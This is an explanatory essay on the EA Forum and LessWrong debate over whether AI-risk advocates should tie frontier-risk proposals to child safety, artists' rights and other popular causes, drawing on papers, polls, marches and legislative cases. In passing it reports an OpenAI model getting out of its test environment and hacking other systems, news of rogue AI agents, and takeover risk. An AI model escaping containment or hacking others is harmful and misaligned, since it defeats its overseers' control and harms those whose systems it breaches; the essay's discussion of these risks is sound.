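# Should AI-risk advocates attach their proposals to child safety, art and other popular causes? The debate on the EA Forum and LessWrong

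## What is being coupled, and why the question arose

People who work on catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether to tie their proposals to causes that already have wide support, such as protecting children from chatbots, artists from unlicensed copying or workers from replacement. Coupling means tying such a proposal to another cause through a shared coalition, public message or bill. These catastrophic risks are called frontier risk, the risk that the most capable AI systems cause mass harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems escape human control. Extinction risk is the part of frontier risk in which advanced AI kills everyone.

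Much of the argument has taken place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whose communities overlap heavily. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. According to the site's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry, the forum launched in 2014 and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, describes itself as a forum for improving human reasoning and decision-making. It became a main venue for discussing whether people could control an AI more intelligent than they are.

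Many writers on both sites give priority to preventing extinction, and they have two arguments for doing so. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the older, philosophical one. If all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. An event that ended humanity would therefore be worse than almost any harm to present people, and even a small chance of it deserves attention. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some of them to set racial bias aside in favour of the far future. The other argument doesn't depend on future generations. Many people in these communities think AI could overpower humanity within a decade or so, in which case today's children would be among the dead. On either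 argument, an advocate will tend to value a law on children's chatbots mainly for its effect on the odds of catastrophe.

### Three kinds of coupling

An invented case helps to separate things that people in the debate often conflate. Suppose an advocate who fears that AI could cause human extinction has a half-hour meeting with a state senator. Constituents have been writing to the senator about companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or confidant, and the senator wants to do something for children.

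The advocate might come with a parents' group. Both want the senator to require safety tests before a company releases a new model. The parents describe what happened to their children, the advocate explains that a capable enough model might escape its developers' control, and nobody hides anything. This is coupling by coalition. A big-tent coalition is an alliance of groups that back a common demand for different reasons. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of human-level AI, works roughly this way. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI so long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

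Coalitions can still lead to concealment. The parents may find talk of extinction embarrassing and ask the advocate to leave it out, and the advocate may agree. Or everyone may ask for "safe AI" without noticing that the parents mean chatbots that never encourage self-harm, while the advocate means systems that cannot seize power. That would be a conflationary alliance, held together by a word its members understand differently. No one has lied in that case, but the senator still doesn't know what the advocate wants.

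In another version, the advocate comes alone and spends the whole half hour on children, and the senator leaves believing that the visitor works on child protection. Here the coupling is in the message, and it does hide the main reason for the visit. The advocate could still open with children, because the senator cares about them, without deceiving anyone, as long as the advocate then says that loss of control is the larger worry and the reason for the visit.

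Or suppose the senator already has a draft bill on children's chatbots, and the advocate asks to add a section requiring the developers of the most capable models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. This is coupling by bill. If the advocate explains what the section is for, the senator can weigh the added opposition against the added benefit. Presenting it as one more protection for children again hides the main reason, and it leaves the senator with no answer when an industry lobbyist asks what the section has to do with children.

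A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Someone might march with parents every month and still refuse to make child safety the headline of their own campaign, or might negotiate a frontier section into a bill without joining any alliance. An argument about one also doesn't necessarily apply to the others. An objection to the silent half hour doesn't count against the open coalition, and evidence that big coalitions pass laws doesn't show that those laws include a frontier provision.

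### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute over allies is older than the worry about children and chatbots. For about a decade it was mainly a split between "AI ethics", which studies proximate harms (those happening now to identifiable people, such as biased decisions about prisoners or job applicants), and "AI safety", which studies future catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Yudkowsky, and the ethics field to critical theory and the social study of science. Safety researchers tend to attribute failures to machines pursuing badly specified goals, and ethics researchers to institutions reproducing old inequities at scale.

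Competition for resources made the disagreement bitter. In a 2016 newspaper essay that Baum quotes at length, the researcher Kate Crawford called warnings about superhuman machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some people who were worried about such machines replied that their problem was far bigger than everyone else's.

Four papers tried to close the gap. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attacked the labels. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, bundle together four separate choices:

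- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at distant ones
- certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or speculative ones
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or only the very large

Each of these is a spectrum, and much work falls in between. Injustice from today's algorithms might be irreversible, which would make it a long-term effect of a near-term system. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that much of the hostility came from the tension between certainty and extremity. Coupling involves the same tension, since an advocate uses a well-documented harm to get people to consider a speculative and far larger one.

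Baum's argument was more tactical. Policymakers mostly care about the near term, so Baum favored work on near-term AI policy, which would teach lawyers the technical details, create government jobs for people who understand AI, and set up institutions that might still exist when advanced systems arrive. Baum also advised stressing near-term harms when talking to AI researchers, since they are easier to persuade about those, and expected that some of the researchers who began to care about society would go on to care about its distant future. This comes close to leading with a secondary concern, although Baum argued for it openly and was trying to change a profession's norms rather than pass a particular bill. The evidence for this approach is thin. Baum's main support for the idea that such norms last is an analogy with norms against slavery and racism, which does little to show that an official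 who has learned about biased sentencing software will know what to do about a system that resists control.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They wrote that policies and collaborations set up now could shape long-term outcomes, and that researchers working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the proposal that bears most directly on coalitions. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they borrowed from legal thought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The parents and the advocate who ask the senator for the same tests have such an agreement. Stix and Maas thought that the opportunity for joint action might close, and they accepted that such agreements have limits. For example, when the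 tests come up for amendment, the parents may be content with tests for flattery and self-harm, and the shared demand gives the advocate no grounds for insisting on more. Writers on the EA Forum later extended these ideas from research to politics, calling for joint campaigns against the AI companies.

Researchers themselves have done little to connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, while 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so researchers may be less divided by field than their collaborations are.

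In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how far each engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". That figure mostly reflects papers that never mention the other field, which get the lowest score, and most technical papers have no reason to mention it. Of the 163 papers that did engage, 72 acknowledged the other field without really dealing with it, 59 tried to bridge the gap and 32 attacked. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack and less likely to try to bridge the gap. A safety advocate looking for partners among ethics researchers should probably expect some of that distrust, though 163 papers is a small sample and gives little evidence about campaigners.

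### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Then a different set of possible allies appeared. Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, an early-2026 essay from a newsletter on AI policy, says that the first societal harms of language models were teenage suicides, not the bioweapons and cyberattacks that safety researchers had been studying. An ethics researcher would dispute that these harms came first, but no earlier harm had reached the public in this way. Child safety became the leading example of a salient issue, an AI harm that already has wide public and political attention.

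Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after talking with chatbots sued the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened inquiries into how seven technology firms' products interact with children. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that by the autumn of 2025, senators from both parties had introduced a federal bill, the GUARD Act, and California's governor had vetoed a state one. Hyperdimensional reported dozens of state bills on AI and children in 2025 and expected well over a hundred in 2026. The lawsuits led OpenAI to introduce age detection, parental controls and content limits for minors before most of these bills could pass.

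None of this establishes how much harm chatbots do to children in general. A lawsuit only alleges a cause, and Hyperdimensional criticizes colleagues who go from a few terrible cases to claiming that chatbots are behind a major decline in children's mental health. The same essay says some political actors treat child safety as an "entry point" for a wider fight against AI. Anyone who comes to a hearing on children's chatbots out of concern about extinction will have to deal with the suspicion that they are doing the same, whether or not they deserve it.

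Transformer reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and that 78% of people in Britain want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. Both questions are easy to say yes to. The American one sets children against an industry's growth, and neither tests whether the same people would support rules for the most capable models, or would change their vote over any of this. The results do suggest a policy window, a period in which public attention makes a new law on some subject unusually likely to pass. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that the attention to children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where before the talk had been about beating China.

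Meanwhile, the safety movement's usual approach of seeking influence mostly from inside companies and governments was becoming less effective. It had worked for a while. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules, and the European Union's AI Act included requirements that safety advocates had pressed for. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Safety advocates who had never needed public support began to wonder where they could find it, and parents were already lobbying state legislatures.

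Three disputes follow from this. The first is whether coalitions add power. PauseAI US is betting that they do, while the policy writer Anton Leicht has argued that a broad movement would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. The second is whether it is honest to lead with a concern one considers secondary, and whether doing so works. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that continued AI development will likely result in extinction and has urged people to say frankly what they fear. The third is whether the resulting laws address frontier risk at all, since a statute can keep a fifteen-year-old away from a companion chatbot without changing how the most capable models are developed.

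## The case for joining other movements

### Different harms, the same companies

The broadest case for an alliance is that AI's different harms have the same cause. In one version, which appeared on the EA Forum in 2023 soon after the release of GPT-4, the argument is roughly that AI systems hurt people only because companies build them and other people use them. If everyone stopped, both biased hiring decisions and the danger of extinction would end. On this view, the work continues because a handful of firms can make decisions that affect everyone without anyone's consent, and that unaccountable power is the root of both problems.

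On this view, the scientific dispute between the ethics and safety camps matters much less than it seems to. Some ethics researchers describe language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding them. If they are right, talk of superintelligence shields the companies while unreliable systems injure people. If the safety camp is right, developing superintelligence is reckless however strictly governments control its release, because those controls can fail. Either way, it makes sense to slow research down, reduce the hype and put the companies under more public scrutiny. An agreement of the kind Stix and Maas proposed would be enough for the two camps to pursue these goals together.

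But problems with the same source may need different remedies. An illustrator who objects to AI companies copying pictures might be satisfied with a licence fee. A company could pay for every picture it trains on, pass every bias audit and still build a system that nobody can control. So the shared-source argument works best for demands that restrict whether companies can build AI at all, such as a pause, and much less well for demands a company can meet by changing a product.

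The precedents for joining other movements are also weaker than they look. Campaigners held back solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) for at least a decade with coalitions much smaller than AI campaigners could assemble, and other coalitions restricted genetically modified crops in some regions. But solar geoengineering, unlike AI, never had an industry with billions of dollars in revenue behind it.

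A simpler reason to broaden the movement is that many potential members don't believe in extinction risk. One EA Forum commenter called that risk "massively overblown" and refused to join a movement devoted only to it, but was willing to join one that dealt with harms already visible. The commenter thought most of their acquaintances felt the same way. Another reader asked which harms the commenter meant and what measures they wanted. The answers matter because a recruit who thinks the extinction argument is wrong has no obvious reason to support rules written to prevent extinction.

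### Quiet fights and loud ones

In 2026, a technology founder who was new to AI safety made a more tactical argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, posted on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, starts with a mismatch between public opinion and policy. In polls, 89% of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI development. Yet Britain's AI bill has stalled, and the EU and the US government have retreated from rules they already had.

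The founder's explanation is that lobbying and campaign donations are most effective when a policy is technical and few voters are watching. The essay reports 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and more than 530 ministerial-level meetings with AI companies and their allies in Britain. It also cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

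Votes, on the other hand, win when the public is paying attention. Once an issue comes up at town halls and candidates have to answer for it, a donation may not make up for the votes a politician would lose. The founder treats the study of 1,800 questions as a description of politics when the public isn't paying attention. That reading is a little too convenient, because the study relied on opinion polls, and pollsters don't usually ask about issues nobody has heard of. Gun control is an awkward case too, as the founder admits, since years of intense public pressure after school shootings produced no federal legislation of the kind campaigners wanted. The founder replies that guns divide Americans by party and that anger about AI and inequality doesn't. This may be true for now, but it makes the whole strategy depend on AI not becoming a partisan issue.

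So campaigners need an issue that will make AI policy loud, and the founder thinks data centres can do this but extinction can't. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centres, and local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. The essay compares a London march against AI risk, which drew about 300 people, with a Pennsylvania petition that gathered 1,800 signatures and stopped a data-centre project. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and residents can block a data-centre project through local planning decisions but can't block a training run that way.

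In the last step, experts turn the pressure into rules. The founder wants the public to make the issue impossible to ignore, and specialists to have workable proposals ready for independent testing before release, incident reporting and outside oversight. A politician who has promised to do something about chatbots and children can then use their draft. The founder doesn't want the public to write the regulations, and points to a recent British AI bill whose drafters used loose, emotive definitions. The founder also wants campaigners to keep support cross-party, because in American climate politics one party adopted the cause and the other turned against it.

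The founder claims only that the extinction argument fails with the general public, and researchers can test this. The founder doesn't want anyone to stop making the argument to legislators. With a staff of three, the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

### Which harms get people to act

The main evidence is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. Anger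 was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on behalf of others they felt responsible for.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, with the most mobilising harm set at 100 and the others placed below it. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act on it, and the real difference in behaviour between the top and the bottom could be modest. The founder points out that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That is impressive, but the figure covers the whole trial and doesn't show that readers of the environmental text signed more often than readers of the extinction text.

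The difference between willingness and action mattered in another trial by the same lab. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. Three of the five made people more willing to act, but only one changed what people did, raising click-throughs to a real petition or a tool for contacting members of parliament by two percentage points. The lab's funding proposal for the AI research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* on Manifund, lists the danger that messages which work in an experiment might not work outside one. It also names the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. Registering a study in advance limits how much a funder's interests could shape the result, but a replication by a group with no links to the climate movement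 would still be useful.

A larger gap for anyone interested in coupling is that the trial measured whether a harm makes people want to do something about AI, and someone who will act on one harm may not support rules about another. A person angry about a data centre's water use may want a different cooling system, and a parent may want age checks, but neither has to care whether an AI developer tests its next model for the ability to escape human control. A better test of the coalition argument would show some people a message about a proximate harm and others a message about extinction, then ask both groups whether they support the same rule on frontier AI.

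Child safety, the cause that advocates now talk about most, wasn't a separate item on the index. The founder suspects that "relationship harms" would have scored much higher if it had included children, and another experiment supports this guess. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which Trippenbach and colleagues wrote with the Seismic Foundation, a group that researches public opinion on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. The paper offers three reasons: people push away thoughts of their own death, they find exponential change hard to imagine, and a story in which everybody dies gives them nobody in particular to identify with or protect.

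The two experiments had similar results for extinction but somewhat different results for jobs, which did only moderately well in the British trial. Surveys of what people worry about produce yet another ranking. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries about AI, they worried most about the replacement of human relationships, then about job loss. So an advocate can't choose the best ally just from a poll of what people fear. The essay also credits Seismic with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about it more. That fall shows that the warnings weren't keeping people worried, but not that a different message would have.

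In experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which the essay also cites, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. They found no sign, at least among the public, of the distraction that Kate Crawford complained of. But the result also weakens the tactical case for keeping extinction out of a joint campaign, since mentioning it apparently doesn't reduce concern about the other causes.

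By the summer of 2026 there was also some evidence for a message that uses both proximate harms and the frontier argument. The US firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave their moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all of them. The sequence began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction to a message may not change how someone votes. Still, an advocate could use this sequence without hiding anything, because it introduces the frontier argument with proximate harms and then makes that argument openly.

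The second stage of that sequence matters because it wasn't available a year earlier. Now that an AI system has broken into other people's computers, advocates can point to a frontier harm that has already happened. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news stories about rogue AI agents and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction can't mobilise anyone. Signing up takes little effort, and the surge came with a burst of news coverage that may not last. But the British trial measured opinion in March, before any of this, so it would be a mistake to treat its ranking as permanent.

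### From Molly Russell to the Online Safety Act

Even if an immediate harm draws public attention to a campaign, the resulting law could cover only that harm. The founder's main evidence that a law can go further comes from Britain. Molly Russell, a schoolgirl, died after seeing harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had recommended to her, and her father made the case public. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* identifies this as the moment when the argument moved from bad content to bad design, and so to the power of the companies behind that design. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than one kind of post. It imposes duties on platforms and requires age checks. Ministers can add new priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes without a new act of parliament. After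 people used the chatbot Grok to make intimate deepfakes, the government extended the law to AI chatbots.

The founder also stresses that the law survived. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, Wikipedia took the government to court over it, and the party Reform UK calls it censorship. Parliament debated repeal and rejected it, and the government tightened the Act in 2026. The founder attributes this to cross-party support for child safety.

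The government introduced its bill in March 2022, six months before the coroner reached a conclusion, so the finding can't have started the legislation, though it may well have strengthened it. Russell's case was one of several pressures on the bill, and an important one.

Enforcement has also been poor. In November, Jitendra (2026) wrote in *Tariffs and conditions apply* that Ofcom had issued 11 fines under the Act and that companies had paid two of them. The forum 4chan answered a fine with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. Ofcom itself said that children were still seeing harmful material. Some of this is because fines are hard to collect from firms abroad, and a frontier developer with offices in London would be easier to reach. Even so, broad public support kept the law in force but did not make it effective.

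The Act spread from social media to chatbots, which are both consumer products. A law about frontier models would have to regulate what a company trains and tests before any customer sees a product. The British case includes no example of a child-safety law being extended that far. The founder acknowledges that the essay's least proven claim is that the rules for present harms overlap with the rules for frontier models.

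Coalitions may be better at defending laws than at extending them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after what the founder calls a bipartisan revolt. Such a freeze threatens a state's rules on both companion chatbots and frontier developers, so people who care about only one of these have a reason to fight it together, even if they disagree about what the states should do. But the vote is poor evidence about who changed senators' minds, because nearly all of them ended up on the same side.

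### Marching together

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. Pull the Plug campaigns mostly on present harms and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. PauseAI advertised the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups and expected it to be the largest protest yet on AI risk.

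The coalition march was probably the largest, though accounts of its size differ. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak and gave Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) put the march at more than 300. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", but no other count supports that. The march was several times larger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people. Some of that growth may have come from growing attention to AI.

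The crowd was as mixed as the organisers had hoped, and nobody had to hide their reason for being there. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who called AI "the thief of everything" on their flag, people worried about data centres and water, and a computer scientist whose main fear was human extinction. Speakers from PauseAI talked about existential risk, while an academic who had won a court case against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, the crowd shouted that they didn't trust technology companies with their jobs, data or children.

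Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, was enthusiastic about the march and found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere, but he kept the two brands clearly distinct. PauseAI UK joined the march with its own sign-up page and its own demands, which concerned slowing frontier development, so that its message would stay on the risks of future AI. Miller also remarked that most people in AI safety like the idea of a big-tent coalition until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. Several LessWrong readers replied with misgivings.

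The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote, "We were asking for a pause," a small sign that the demand reached people outside PauseAI. But the volunteer also described the mood as "a collective intake of breath", which sounds gentler than a halt to frontier development, so the march may have been partly a conflationary alliance, in which people use the same word to mean different things.

Later in the year the former partners led separate marches, PauseAI UK's March Against AI Extinction on 21 November and Pull the Plug's march with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call to join the December march, objected to misinformation, surveillance, data centres and copyright theft, and did not mention extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to the November march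 and hundreds to the December one.

On those figures, a march with extinction in its name drew at least as many people as one about harms that supposedly motivate people much more. The comparison is weak evidence, because PauseAI UK had just gained tens of thousands of supporters, and the organisers, dates and publicity all differed. The February coalition may also have helped PauseAI UK find some of the people who came in November. But anyone who treats the small February turnout as proof that extinction doesn't mobilise people, as the founder did, should also give the November turnout some weight.

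In the United States, a broader coalition formed around a single demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest on 20 October 2026, lists National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen as partners alongside Stop the AI Race. It also quotes someone who believes AI "could kill all humans" and puts the chance above 10%. The organisers evidently didn't think that fear would drive the nurses away. It is less clear whether the nurses and Stop the AI Race would accept the same law, because the slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't specify what to freeze or what would justify lifting the freeze.

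## The case against leading with a secondary concern

People who object to an advocate talking only about children in a half-hour meeting with a senator tend to complain both that the advocate is being dishonest and that the tactic won't work. These complaints need different evidence, because whether the bill passes doesn't show whether the message was honest.

### Whether it is dishonest

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to say so plainly, above all in Washington. In the comments, he proposes testing whether a speaker has named the key issue and conveyed how dire they think it is. Saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes, provided the speaker believes it. A speaker who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger fails by saying that everyone can agree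 it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons.

Whether a remark passes the test depends on what the speaker believes, so a biosecurity specialist who worries mainly about bioweapons could make the second remark and pass. People who are less confident of extinction than Soares can also pass, and for them a moderate message may be the frank one. One such commenter suggested saying that there is a real threat and that society should do more about it. Another explained that someone who puts the risk at around 25% can't honestly just call for a stop, because a badly designed stop could make many possible futures much worse.

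As a moral rule, though, this asks for more than not lying. People support bills for several reasons, and a senator doesn't expect each visitor to rank theirs. The silent half hour is deceptive because the advocate lets the senator form a false belief about why the visit is happening, and relies on that belief. An advocate who can't be frank can still say that there is something they won't discuss, as the EA Forum post *You aren’t in charge of the Overton Window* (2026) recommends.

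### Whether it fails

Soares also thinks the tactic backfires. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gives four arguments against talking about job loss, bioterrorism or data-centre water use instead of extinction.

His first argument is that listeners tend to notice when a speaker leads with a secondary concern. The speaker's arguments sound "off", because whatever makes the cause secondary to the speaker also weakens the case for it. Listeners then conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and a poor ally either way. This is plausible but hard to check, because successful concealment goes unnoticed.

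One example is ControlAI, which campaigned against deepfakes before it turned to superintelligence full time. In the comments on Alfour (2026), *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called the deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mostly to slow AI down. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current strategy, denied that it was misleading. Habryka already knew what ControlAI feared, but an ordinary reader of the campaign page wouldn't have, and a senator might not notice that concern either until an industry lobbyist pointed it out.

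The second argument is that the indirect approach is unnecessary. Soares describes a dinner where people worried about AI were willing to mention only that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that AI could begin improving itself, perhaps within three years, and wipe everyone out.

The third argument is that rules dealing with deepfakes, or even with bioterrorism, won't stop a company from building superintelligence. Soares accepts that there "isn't zero overlap" and that pointing it out can win support. But he thinks it extremely unlikely that governments will stumble into an adequate response to a problem they aren't looking at.

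Finally, there may be too little time to move people gradually from worrying about familiar harms to worrying about superintelligence. But a lack of time can also be a reason to ally with other causes. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a LessWrong essay from the time of the artists' protest on the portfolio site ArtStation, argues against adopting the artists' policies but makes an exception if very powerful AI is less than five years away. Helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible", it says. Whether a short deadline favours speaking frankly about superintelligence or working with any available ally depends on which could produce a useful law sooner.

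### How good the evidence for frankness is

Soares's main evidence is how people responded to the book, which does not soften its thesis. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise and one said they had no time. The other, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but said the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. People only very distantly connected to Soares and Yudkowsky, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

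Soares is open about how much selection there was. Most famous people who received cold emails didn't reply. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. That last group matters most for an argument about politics. A politician risks very little by praising a book in private, and the praise may only be politeness.

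Even the seven endorsements are limited evidence. Soares doesn't explain how he chose them, and people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons and terrorism may find catastrophe easier to discuss than a state senator does. There is also no comparison group, because nobody sent similar officials an equally well-written book about chatbots and children. The endorsements are good evidence that a blunt warning doesn't make officials stop listening, as some people in Washington had apparently believed it would, but much weaker evidence that it works better than leading with a secondary concern.

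Alfour counts 112 British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign, after briefings with more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year. Advisers had warned that politicians couldn't be told about extinction or binding regulation. Alfour concludes that persuading lawmakers is the easiest step, and that the hard part is getting their attention and telling them about the problem at all.

One commenter argued that signing a statement shows little more than that an MP is uneasy about AI. Only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members; the rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres.

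An amendment in Parliament has since provided stronger evidence than signatures. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, an EA Forum assessment, says the amendment would give the government binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, including two of ControlAI's signatories. Parliament hadn't considered it when the assessment appeared, and tabling an amendment is far from passing one. Still, these MPs proposed a measure on frontier AI because of the risks from frontier AI itself.

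American lawmakers have also discussed existential risk from AI among themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news report that Rep. Min's office posted in April 2026, describes a congressional roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". It also describes members asking about pornographic likenesses and about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots. An advocate there could have discussed extinction without embarrassment, but would have found several people more interested in other AI issues.

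### The dispute over SB 1047

The sharpest disagreement in the comments on *A case for courage* is about SB 1047, a California bill covering the most capable AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares says it "more or less" required companies to file annual safety reports. That understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. But he is right that the bill wasn't presented as a response to a looming threat of extinction.

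Soares knew some of the drafters and had advised them to name the extinction threat and write rules strong enough to meet it. After the veto, one of them told him that the outcome had proved this advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that AI regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the big companies. Soares took this as a sign that politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He thinks it looked "fishy" for people who believed everyone might die to be asking for annual reports.

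One commenter replied that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. The commenter asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have.

Soares could not name such a person. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight. He still argued that SB 1047 did harm even as an idea, because it gave everyone following the debate the impression that serious people don't mention extinction and that paperwork could more or less handle the danger. The commenter still thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

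The commenter judged a bill by its chance of becoming law and the good it would do if it passed, while Soares cared at least as much about what it taught people. The commenter has the stronger case on passage and effects. Soares's evidence about what a bill teaches is thin, because politicians friendly to the industry would have had reason to bring up China whatever the bill said about extinction. Soares acknowledges that he and the drafter each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed. The drafter later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

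SB 1047 is also limited as evidence about coupling, because it played down a concern about frontier AI and didn't lead with children or artists. If Soares is right about the bill, one that hides a frontier AI section behind child protection should look even more suspicious. If the commenter is right, the drafters' caution doesn't show whether a popular cause would have brought in the missing votes.

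### When PauseAI tried to recruit artists

A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI's global organisation described a more direct test in the same comments. A newcomer had suggested that starting with job losses and deepfakes might make people more willing to hear about extinction later. The campaigner had once believed something similar, hoping that people who joined PauseAI for any reason would come to worry about extinction, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral reasons too.

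Recruiting artists was harder than expected. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but there was "literally zero uptake". A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner wasn't sure why, but concluded that every action should lead with extinction, even when a current event provides the occasion. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, the speeches and even a comic sketch presented extinction as a major reason to care.

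This is one person's recollection, without figures for how many people saw the posts. A shared link from an unfamiliar group is also a weak form of coalition, and the illustrators who joined the 2026 London march show that artists will turn out in other circumstances. Still, the episode is evidence against the assumption that people angry about one AI harm can readily be recruited to a campaign about another, which the Social Change Lab trial did not test.

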